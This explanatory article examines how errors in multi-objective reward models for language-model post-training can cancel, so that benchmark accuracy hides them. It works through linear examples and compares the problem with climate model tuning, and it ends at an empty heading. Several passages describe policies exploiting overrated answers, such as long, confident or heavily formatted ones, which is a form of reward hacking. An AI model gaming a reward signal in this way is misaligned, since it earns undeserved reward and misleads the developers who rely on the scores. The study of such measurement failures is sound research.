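# Compensating Errors in Reward Models Tuned to Many Objectives

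## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for its errors to cancel?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use these scores in post-training, the stage when they turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited set of judgements, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to score the rest.

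Developers can often score mathematics and code more simply, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the program against tests. General conversation has no such check, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models*, and developers still depend on learned scores there.

### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The label may come from a person, from another language model or from an automatic check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard way to turn such pairs into a scoring function. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer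 $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

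This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the parameters change mostly in response to pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just gets right. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 points to both changes nothing. Each score is a total, and the formula has no separate term for correctness, safety or any other single quality.

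### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is the thing the language model learns to increase. The usual name for the language model in this role is the policy, written $\pi$. The objective, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Skill-RM*, is the highest possible average score. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, this means

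$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Each training step draws a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, has the policy answer it, scores the answer, and changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) studies best-of-n selection with 32 sampled answers per question. Both procedures search for whatever scores highest, including any answer the reward model overrates.

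### One score or several

An assistant has to satisfy several objectives that can conflict. For example, the safest reply to an alarming question may be the least helpful one. Developers have two main ways to cover many objectives with one reward model.

The simpler approach is to mix all the preference pairs together and train a model to output a single score. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, is a prominent example. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained it using only the Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million drawn from public datasets. A model trained this way has no separate output for each objective. Its balance between brevity and thoroughness, for example, comes from the mixture of pairs and is not stated as a number anywhere.

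The alternative is to give each attribute its own score $r_k$ and combine the scores with weights $w_k$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

ArmoRM, an open model from 2024, works roughly like this. According to Wang and colleagues, it was trained on 569,000 samples rated on 19 attributes, with each sample rated on only some of them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes how a small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights, so that correctness can count for more in one conversation than in another. Other systems combine their scores without a weighted trade-off at the top level. ReVeR, the reward model Liu and Wang built in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), ranks answers first by how many mandatory requirements they meet, and uses graded qualities only to separate answers that meet the same number.

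Whether a reward model learns from separate attribute scores or from plain preference pairs may not matter much for benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture both ways and got an average of 66.2 with 19 attributes and 65.8 with preference pairs, though the two versions learned from different datasets of different sizes. The choice matters more to anyone looking for hidden errors, because an outsider can check a separate correctness score against the facts but can't check a single total that way.

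### Scalar and generative reward models

Reward models that return a number directly are called scalar reward models. A generative reward model first writes text, usually a list of criteria or a critique of the answers, and then gives a verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design that lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter, derives criteria from those, and then picks a winner. Some generative models can also use tools. For example, the judge in ReVeR runs short Python programs to count words or check a format, which language models often do badly by reading alone.

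Many generative models compare two answers side by side, while a scalar model scores each answer separately. Side-by-side comparison brings a weakness of its own, since the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, showed answers in both orders to Qwen3-8B, a general language model with instructions to pick the better one, and its choice flipped in 22% of cases. For a Skywork-Reward-V2 model the figure was 0.2%. (Qwen3-8B gave only a label and a confidence here, without written reasons, so the result concerns the comparison format more than the reasoning.)

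Generative reward models take longer to run than models that output only a number, because they write out reasons for their verdicts. People can inspect these reasons, but the reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

### The benchmarks

A preference benchmark is a fixed set of prompts whose answers are already labelled. The basic measure is label accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the answer labelled as better higher than the other. Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in the literature.

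- The oldest is Ai2's *RewardBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, with pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The pairs in *RewardBench* often differ by something small that a reader can check, such as a bug or a false fact. The model wins a pair if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing yields 50%.
- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the user's request) and ties. In five of them the model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model does well there if every correct answer beats every wrong one without large gaps among the correct ones. The final score is the plain average of the six.
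- RM-Bench tests whether style sways the score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 1,327 prompts, covering chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, one where the right reply is a refusal and one where the prompt only sounds dangerous. Each answer exists in three styles, from brief to long and heavily formatted, and comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives the 3×3 grid that *RM-OPD* (2026) mentions. "Hard" accuracy comes from the cells in which the wrong answer has the showier style, "easy" accuracy from those in which the right answer has it, and "normal" accuracy from pairs in matching styles.
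- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves. One measures agreement with human preferences. The other uses questions with checkable answers from five existing tests of science, mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and scores both pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selection.
- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, in pairs and in a best-of-n format where the preferred answer has to beat every other candidate. Malik and colleagues class it among the benchmarks that measure agreement with a judge, human or machine, and not correctness.
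- JudgeBench pairs two answers by the same language model, one objectively correct and the other plausible but wrong, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *FastGuide* (2026) gives this description. Guessing yields 50%.

An RM-Bench average can hide large differences in accuracy between difficulty levels. Liu and colleagues list an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, at 88.9% on easy comparisons, 71.9% on normal ones and 42.1% on hard ones. Its average of 67.6% seems mediocre but usable, yet the model did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons.

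The best models have since improved a lot. In the 2026 papers, OpenRS has the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. This generative system, from *Open Rubric System* (2026), writes criteria for each pair of answers and uses an unmodified language model as the judge. Skill-RM, also generative, chooses among rubrics, checklists and code checkers for each prompt. The table compares them with two sets of scores for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model. A third party measured the first set in 2026. The developers reported the second in 2025 for an experimental version, and it also covers PPE and RMB.

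| Reward model | Reported by | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE preference / correctness | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS (Qwen3-235B) | *Open Rubric System* | – | 90.7 | 93.0 | – | – | 91.6 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Chen and colleagues | – | 85.0 | 91.5 | – | – | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Nandakishore | 97.6 | 87.6 (without ties) | 92.3 | – | – | 76.4 |
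| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, 40M version) | Liu and colleagues | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 79.8 / 87.2 | 89.3 | 83.4 |

With a different language model, gpt-oss-120b, as judge, OpenRS reaches 93.3 on JudgeBench. These rows are not strictly comparable, because OpenRS compares answers in both orders and accepts a preference only if the two runs agree, whereas Skywork-Reward-V2 scores each answer alone. Reported scores vary even for the same model. Liu and colleagues report 59.7 for ArmoRM on JudgeBench, while Wang and colleagues report 53.2, so gaps of a few points between papers deserve little weight.

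### Errors that cancel

Compensating errors are two or more errors with opposite effects, so that the total looks right although its parts are wrong.

Suppose a traveller allows 60 minutes for the drive to the airport and 20 minutes for the security queue. Each actually takes 40 minutes. The total is still 80 minutes, so the traveller always reaches the gate on time and has no reason to doubt either estimate. Then the traveller stays at a hotel beside the terminal, allows 5 minutes for the walk and the usual 20 for security, and misses the flight. Checking a map and correcting only the drive estimate would have made the plan for the usual trip worse, because it would then allow 60 minutes for a journey that takes 80.

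The same could happen inside a reward model's score. Suppose a model gives 2 undeserved points to long answers and takes 2 undeserved points away from answers full of caveats. If the long answers in a benchmark are also the ones with the caveats, the errors cancel, and the model ranks each pair of answers as it would with neither error. The Bradley–Terry loss is also the same, since it depends only on total scores. But a policy that learns to write long answers without caveats would receive the full 2 undeserved points.

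Cancellation can be confused with averaging and with shortcuts. An average can hide a weakness in one domain, but the results by domain will show it. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, averages 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but scores 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following. Cancellation happens within the score of a single answer, or in the difference between two scores, so a breakdown by domain may not reveal it. A shortcut is a single wrong cue that happens to give right answers on the test data. A model that always favours the longer answer will pass any test in which the longer answer is better, even if no errors cancel. Chen, Huang and colleagues are referring to shortcuts such as length and formatting when they warn of "a correct preference on the wrong evaluation basis". Label accuracy cannot distinguish between a shortcut, a pair of cancelling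 errors and sound judgement, because all three can rank the right answer first.

This matters most for reward models that developers tune to many objectives at once. The question is whether such a model can do well on each of half a dozen benchmarks because its errors cancel, and how anyone would know. If it can, good results on all of them are weaker evidence of accurate judgement than they seem, because errors need not show up on any benchmark. There are few direct measurements of this in reward models. Climate and turbulence modellers have met the same problem and, unlike most builders of reward models, have often been able to measure the parts as well as the total.

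## How can errors cancel on every benchmark at once?

Suppose each answer is described by a list of numbers $x$ that measure attributes such as correctness, length and amount of formatting. Suppose also that the score an answer deserves is a weighted sum of these numbers, $w \cdot x$, and that the reward model computes a weighted sum with weights $v$. The model's weight error is $e = v - w$.

A benchmark pair matters only through the difference between its two answers. Let $d$ be the attributes of the better answer minus those of the worse one. The better answer deserves to win by $w \cdot d$, and the model gives it a lead of

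$$v \cdot d = w \cdot d + e \cdot d$$

The last term, the margin error, has one part for each attribute, and the parts can have opposite signs. If they add up to zero (that is, if $d$ is orthogonal to $e$), the model's margin is exactly right even though its weights are wrong. Label accuracy only requires the correct ranking, which the model still produces if $e \cdot d$ is not large enough to reverse the sign of $w \cdot d$. For example, if the better response should lead by 3 points, the model still ranks it first with an error of 2.9 points in the wrong direction.

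Scalar reward models typically end in a weighted sum. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes this final step as $r = w_r^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a long vector of internal features and $b$ is a constant. But those features are unlabeled, two answers can differ in many of them at once, and training can change the features as well as the weights. The score an answer deserves also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The algebra therefore shows that errors can cancel, but not how often they do.

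### Differences that are not errors

Some differences between $v$ and $w$ don't affect rankings. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged, even though $v - w$ is no longer zero. A bonus that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the ranking either, since both answers receive it. A fair measure of $e$ therefore has to put $v$ and $w$ on the same scale first and ignore anything that all answers to a prompt share.

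*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data, and that this ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. So an error along a direction in which answers never vary can be ignored.

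The intended use matters here, because scale is irrelevant to best-of-n selection but not to reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that this training aims for:

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

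Doubling all the scores moves the policy further from where it began, exactly as halving $\beta$ does. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore train different policies.

### A worked example

Suppose responses have three attributes, correctness, length and formatting, and only correctness matters. With the attributes in that order, $w = (1, 0, 0)$. If the model's score is correctness + 2 × length − 2 × formatting, its weight error is $(0, 2, -2)$.

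The benchmark has three pairs. In the first, the right answer is one unit longer and one unit more formatted than the wrong one, which gives $d = (1, 1, 1)$. In the second, it is two units longer and two units more formatted, $(1, 2, 2)$, and in the third it is one unit shorter and one unit less formatted, $(1, -1, -1)$. The model scores the right answers higher by $1 + 2 - 2$, $1 + 4 - 4$ and $1 - 2 + 2$, which all equal 1, the correct lead. The table also shows what happens after a developer removes one of the errors, and how each model scores a new pair in which the wrong answer is two units longer than the right one and has the same formatting.

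| Weights | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, −1) | Pairs right | Lead given to the long, plain, wrong answer (−1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | −1 |
| Original model: (1, 2, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Length error removed: (1, 0, −2) | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 of 3 | −1 |
| Formatting error removed: (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 5 | −1 | 2 of 3 | 3 |

The original model prefers the long, plain, wrong answer by 3 points. Removing only the length error fixes that, and brings the weights closer to the truth, but benchmark accuracy falls from 3 of 3 to 1 of 3. (The repaired model has its own weakness: it would overrate a wrong answer with very little formatting.)

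More training on the same pairs would not correct the error. With fixed features, each step on a pair changes the weights by a multiple of that pair's difference $d$, and no combination of these three differences points along $(0, 1, -1)$, the direction of the error.

Tuning can create the second error. Suppose the length weight is stuck at 2 for structural reasons and the developer can adjust only the formatting weight. The model gets 2 of 3 pairs right when the formatting weight is at its true value, 0, and all 3 when it is anywhere between −2.5 and −1. A developer who tunes for accuracy will therefore move the formatting weight away from its true value to compensate for the length weight. Climate modellers have encountered the same problem in physical models.

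### Why another benchmark may not help

In all three pairs, the right answer's lead in formatting equals its lead in length. Any other pair with that property, such as $(1, 5, 5)$ or $(3, -4, -4)$, also has a margin error of zero. The model would get every such pair right, even if a developer collected a million of them from several independent benchmarks. A new benchmark can expose the error only if it includes pairs where the two leads differ. For example, in $(1, -2, 0)$ the right answer is shorter than the wrong one and has the same formatting, and the model scores it 3 points lower.

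If the errors cancel only partly, a larger contrast in a direction already tested can make the model choose the wrong response. With a formatting weight of −1.5, the model still gets the three original pairs right, but on $(1, -3, -3)$ the better response's lead is $1 - 6 + 4.5 = -0.5$.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, proved the general version for Bradley–Terry models with known attributes. Unlimited comparisons determine the weights if and only if the differences between the compared items span every direction in attribute space. Otherwise, the error in the part of the weights outside the span can be arbitrarily large. Their model also allows for judges who look only at the few attributes that stand out in a given pair, so if a judge ignores length when comparing two answers, the comparison provides no information about the length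 weight, even if the answers differ in length.

A bound on estimation error from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, has the same gap. With $n$ comparisons over $k$ attributes, they show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ (and for some constant $C$)

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e \cdot d_i)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

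The left side is the typical margin error on the pairs in the data, and it shrinks as the data grow. It does not measure the size of $e$, which has a length of about 2.8 in the worked example even though the left side is zero. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects, because the data contain too little information about some of the answers.

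More benchmarks narrow the possibilities. If the score is a weighted sum, each comparison rules out the weights that would get it wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes how this leaves a whole region of weights consistent with every comparison. But a smaller region is not necessarily more accurate. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) cites a 2018 hydrology study in which Her and Seong fitted a model to several criteria at once, such as high, low and seasonal river flow. This left far fewer parameter sets that fitted equally well, but did not make the model generalise better.

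Some attributes tend to occur together in real answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French site where people compare two chatbots' answers, and found that longer answers tend to contain more formatting. The estimated effect of formatting on votes fell from 20.4% to 11.0% after the analysis controlled for length and vocabulary. Lamparth and colleagues had eight language models respond to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. These overlaps are far from perfect, so exact cancellation over a large benchmark seems unlikely, but partial cancellation on many of its pairs is more plausible.

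Lamparth and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn about a repair from any fixed benchmark. They describe four cases with the same reward model, repair and benchmark but different starting policies. After training, the repair succeeds with the first policy, succeeds but strengthens another bias with the second, fails and strengthens another bias with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. Every score computed from the benchmark is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward, because the trained policies write answers unlike those in the benchmark. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that most repairs are like this.

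### Shortcuts and random errors

A model that relies on the length shortcut, with weights $(0, 1, 0)$, gets $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 2)$ right. It computes only length, although its two weight errors, ignoring correctness and rewarding length, sum to zero on $(1, 1, 1)$. The distinction between this shortcut and compensating errors matters in practice because the usual remedy for the shortcut is to add pairs in which the right answer is shorter. The pair $(1, -1, -1)$ exposes the length shortcut but not the compensating errors.

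Shortcuts are one case of underspecification, in which several models do equally well on data like the training set but differ elsewhere. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models to answer questions about images while forcing them to rely on different features. Three of the models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data although they used different visual clues. Compensating errors would be another way for models to agree on a test but disagree on other data, though Teney and colleagues did not look for them.

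Random errors lower label accuracy. If the model had the true weights but added an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score, it would rank a pair with a deserved lead of 1 correctly only about 76% of the time. The mean of many scores would still be nearly right because the errors average out. Compensating errors are systematic, so they recur on every pair of the same type and can leave label accuracy at 100%.

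Combining several models also works best on random errors. Teney and colleagues note that the standard method, averaging the models' predictions, relies on their errors being uncorrelated. But language models that serve as judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 92 cases that one judge had gotten wrong on a set of medical questions and gave them to three language models. The models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

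### Where errors can offset each other

In the worked example, errors cancel between attributes within one comparison. This is the most troublesome case because each individual verdict is right. Real reward models have biases that could cancel in this way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias. All five favoured confident wording, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". One of these newer models would therefore make two errors of opposite sign on an answer that is both long and confident. Fein and colleagues measured each bias separately and did not test whether they cancel.

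Errors can also offset each other between items in a benchmark. This can't raise label accuracy, which counts every wrong verdict against the model, but it can make an average look right. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of chatbots' memory for facts about their users, classified two language-model judges' errors by hand. One judge, POLLUX, was too harsh in 37 cases and too lenient in 21, so its 58 errors would put a count of correct answers off by only 16. The other, DeepSeek-R1, was too harsh in 11 cases and too lenient in 36.

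*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives a clearer example. It tests an existing length correction on FsfairX, a reward model that favours long answers. The correction estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that part. On RM-Bench, accuracy on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the showier style, rose from 49.8% to 80.1%. On easy comparisons it fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. The overall score barely changed, from 71.33% to 71.28%, although the model had gone from favouring showy answers to favouring plain ones.

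Errors can also cancel between benchmarks when someone averages the results. Lamparth and colleagues tested the same length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaging the two results would suggest less bias than either benchmark shows.

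The last place errors can cancel is between the model and the labels. If the labellers favour long answers and the model has the same bias, the model agrees with the labels and the benchmark records no error. Strictly, this is shared error rather than cancellation, since both errors point the same way and only their difference is zero, but the effect on the score is similar. If labellers give length a weight of 2, they will choose the wrong answer in a pair like $(1, -1, 0)$, and a reward model with the true weights will lose a point for disagreeing.

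There is good evidence that labels favour length. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a public collection of human judgements, people chose the clearly longer answer 2.7 times as often as the shorter one, and that the ratio for answers with formatting was the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they want from a chatbot with how they rate its answers. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Not all of this is error, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Reward models also seem to favour length more than the people they imitate do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a skew toward length of 60.1% in the models it tested and 33.7% in people. Extra training to reduce this bias and two others brought the models' figure down to 45.2% and lowered RewardBench performance by only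 about 0.9%, so the benchmark scores had given little sign of the difference.

### Why repairing one error can lower a score

In the worked example, removing the length error lowered accuracy because nothing was left to offset the formatting error. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured a similar effect in language-model judges rather than reward models. Three judges decided whether coding agents had fixed real software problems, and Li checked their verdicts by running the projects' tests. The verdicts were used to estimate how much each new version of an agent improved on the last. Judges make mistakes on every version, which blurs the difference between good and bad work and shrinks the measured improvement. They also made mistakes that depended on the version, and these favoured the newer one by 6.8 points on average. The total error favoured the newer version by only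 2.8 points, so the shrinkage must have offset about 4 points.

Li then tried a standard correction for the shrinkage, using the judge's known error rates on the old version. The average absolute error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because errors no longer cancelled. The correction also divides the remaining error by a measure of the judge's accuracy. For a judge with the median error rates of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the three judges, this would multiply the remaining error by about four.

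The results for reward models are less dramatic. Fein and colleagues removed the internal directions associated with length, uncertainty and position from their five models and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any change, 69.3% without the length direction, 70.1% without the uncertainty direction and 69.3% with all three removed. If length and uncertainty errors had been cancelling on a large scale, removing one direction should have lowered accuracy a lot and removing both should have restored most of the loss, but neither happened. This is evidence against strong cancellation between those two biases on that benchmark, although averaging over models with opposite length biases could hide some cancellation.

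A drop in accuracy after a repair doesn't prove that errors were cancelling, either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that filtering biased pairs out of the training data reduced a model's preference for bold text and lists but also substantially lowered its RewardBench score. The filter may have removed useful examples. Accuracy can also drop because the benchmark's labels share the bias or because the repair overshoots, as it did with FsfairX.

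Developers often limit how far a repair may lower accuracy. *BiasReducer*, for example, chooses the strength of each correction so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. Even a single correction improved all five reward models on each of three benchmarks designed to expose bias, by 6.0 to 15.7 points on average. This suggests that the biases it targeted were mostly not cancelling there. But such a limit would reject the length repair in the worked example, which lowers accuracy by two pairs out of three, and the model would keep both errors.

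## What did climate modellers find when they tuned one model to many observations?

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of cells and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical cell width of 25 to 300 km, far wider than most clouds. Modellers therefore write parameterizations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of small processes from the average conditions in a cell. A simple one might use a cell's humidity and temperature to calculate how much of it is cloudy. A more elaborate one might treat all the clouds in the cell as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface.

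These formulas contain numbers that nobody knows precisely, such as how large cloud droplets must grow before they turn into rain. Some don't correspond to anything an instrument could measure. Ice crystals fall at many speeds, for example, but a parameterization may need one average speed for a whole cell. Tuning means choosing these numbers so that the model's output matches selected observations.

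### Balancing the energy budget

When tuning, modellers care most about the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) from the Sun and sends nearly all of it back to space as reflected sunlight and infrared radiation. The remainder, about 0.5 W/m², warms the ocean. Small errors in this balance matter because a change of 1 W/m² typically makes a model 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer or colder.

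Clouds are the obvious thing to adjust because their net cooling effect, about 20 W/m², is uncertain by several W/m². A modeller can therefore shift the energy balance by 1 W/m² without contradicting any observation of clouds. For example, making ice crystals fall faster leaves fewer ice clouds, so the model absorbs more sunlight but also loses more infrared radiation. The modeller looks for a fall speed at which the sunlight absorbed equals the infrared radiation lost.

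Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 survey in which 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as the right energy balance. The survey asked about 26 possible targets, and 70% of the centres rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as decisive. At least a third of the centres rated each of eight targets as very important or decisive, so a typical model has to satisfy several targets at once. More centres frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals (65%) than any others.

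Many combinations of cloud parameters give the same energy balance. Berry (2020) notes that climate models differ greatly in how much cloud and liquid water they contain but agree well on how much clouds affect radiation, and takes this as a sign of tuning. Some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because adjusting a parameter can also compensate for faults elsewhere in the model, often ones they haven't identified.

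### Three versions of one model

The clearest demonstration comes from CM3, a model built at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton. It was the laboratory's first coupled atmosphere-ocean model to include the effect of aerosols on clouds. Aerosols are small particles, many of them from pollution, that make clouds more reflective and longer-lasting. Both changes cool the planet and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, though nobody knows exactly how much.

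Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, built two alternative versions of CM3 by changing the droplet radius at which cloud water starts to turn into rain. The radius is 8.2 micrometres in the standard model, 6.0 in CM3w and 10.6 in CM3c, according to Science of Doom's *Models On and Off the Catwalk* (2017), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. A larger radius delays rain and leaves more cloud, which upsets the energy balance. Golaz and colleagues restored the balance by adjusting two other uncertain parameters, one for how quickly clouds lose water by mixing with the surrounding air and one that affects how water vapour condenses onto aerosols. They report in a conference abstract, *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, that all the cloud parameters stayed within the range of the laboratory's other models.

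They then simulated the years 1860 to 2005 five times with each version. The climate of 1981–2000 was nearly indistinguishable in all three, but the twentieth-century warming was very different. CM3w warmed by 0.57 °C, the standard model by 0.22 °C and CM3c by almost nothing, while the observed warming was between 0.53 and 0.59 °C. The cooling effect of aerosols on clouds differed between versions by as much as 1.2 W/m². Present-day observations had not constrained this effect, because the other parameters could be adjusted to offset the differences. Golaz and colleagues concluded that the warming such a model predicts for the twentieth century is "to a large degree, tunable".

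CM3w matches both the present climate and the past warming, but Golaz and colleagues considered its radius of 6.0 micrometres less realistic than CM3c's 10.6. In *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations*, Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens (2013) compared all three versions with satellite data on how rain forms in warm clouds, and found the reverse of the ranking for past warming.

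| Version | Radius at which rain starts to form | Twentieth-century warming | Match with satellite data on rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 micrometres | 0.57 °C | Worst |
| CM3 (standard) | 8.2 micrometres | 0.22 °C | In between |
| CM3c | 10.6 micrometres | Almost none | Best |
| Observed | – | 0.53–0.59 °C | – |

Suzuki and colleagues infer that the model contains compensating errors. If CM3c forms rain most realistically but warms far too little, something else in the model must also be wrong, and the unrealistic radius in CM3w offsets it. The comparison is strong evidence that errors cancel, but it doesn't identify the second error or measure its size. A year later, Golaz, Suzuki and Guo (2014), in *Confronting Climate Model Simulations with Satellite-Based Evaluation of Warm Rain Formation*, still said the contradiction implied compensating errors "at a fundamental level", without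 naming the second error.

The result resembles the worked example with length and formatting. The climate model's errors cancelled on present-day observations, as the reward model's always did on the benchmark pairs. A century of rising pollution then exposed them, as the new pair did in the example.

### Different models, similar warming

Errors can also compensate between the two quantities that largely determine how much a model warms. One is radiative forcing, the change in the energy balance that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other outside influences impose. The other is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide doubles. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximation for the warming under a gradually increasing forcing $F$:

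$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is negative, and its size is the extra energy the planet loses to space per degree of warming. The closer $\lambda$ is to zero, the higher the sensitivity.

Suppose two models both have $\kappa = 0.8$. Model A has $\lambda = -1.2$ and a forcing of 1.7 W/m², so it warms by $1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85$ °C. Model B is more sensitive, with $\lambda = -0.7$, but its aerosols cool more strongly and reduce its forcing to 1.275 W/m². It warms by $1.275 / 1.5$, which is also 0.85 °C. The historical record can't tell them apart on this measure. If greenhouse gases then add another 3 W/m² while aerosols stay the same, A warms by a further 1.5 °C and B by 2.0 °C. In the long run a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 W/m², warms A by about 3.1 °C and B by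 about 5.3 °C. (The numbers are invented, but the values of $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ lie within the range of real models.)

The same formula also explains the spread among the versions of CM3. The denominator is about 2 in the average model, so a 1.2 W/m² difference in aerosol cooling should change the warming by about 0.6 °C, which is close to the gap between CM3w and CM3c.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in real models. Total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two across the models, and those with higher sensitivity tended to have less forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosol forcing, which varied threefold.

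A team can fit its model to past warming without planning to. Hourdin and colleagues point out that it can stop changing a sensitive parameter once the model matches the past warming, replace a formula that it suspects of making the warming too strong, or leave out an uncertain process such as the effect of aerosols on clouds. Modellers disagree about whether this is legitimate. In the 2014 survey, 35% rated twentieth-century warming as a very important or decisive target, and 30% would not consider it at all during development.

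### What agreement with past warming can prove

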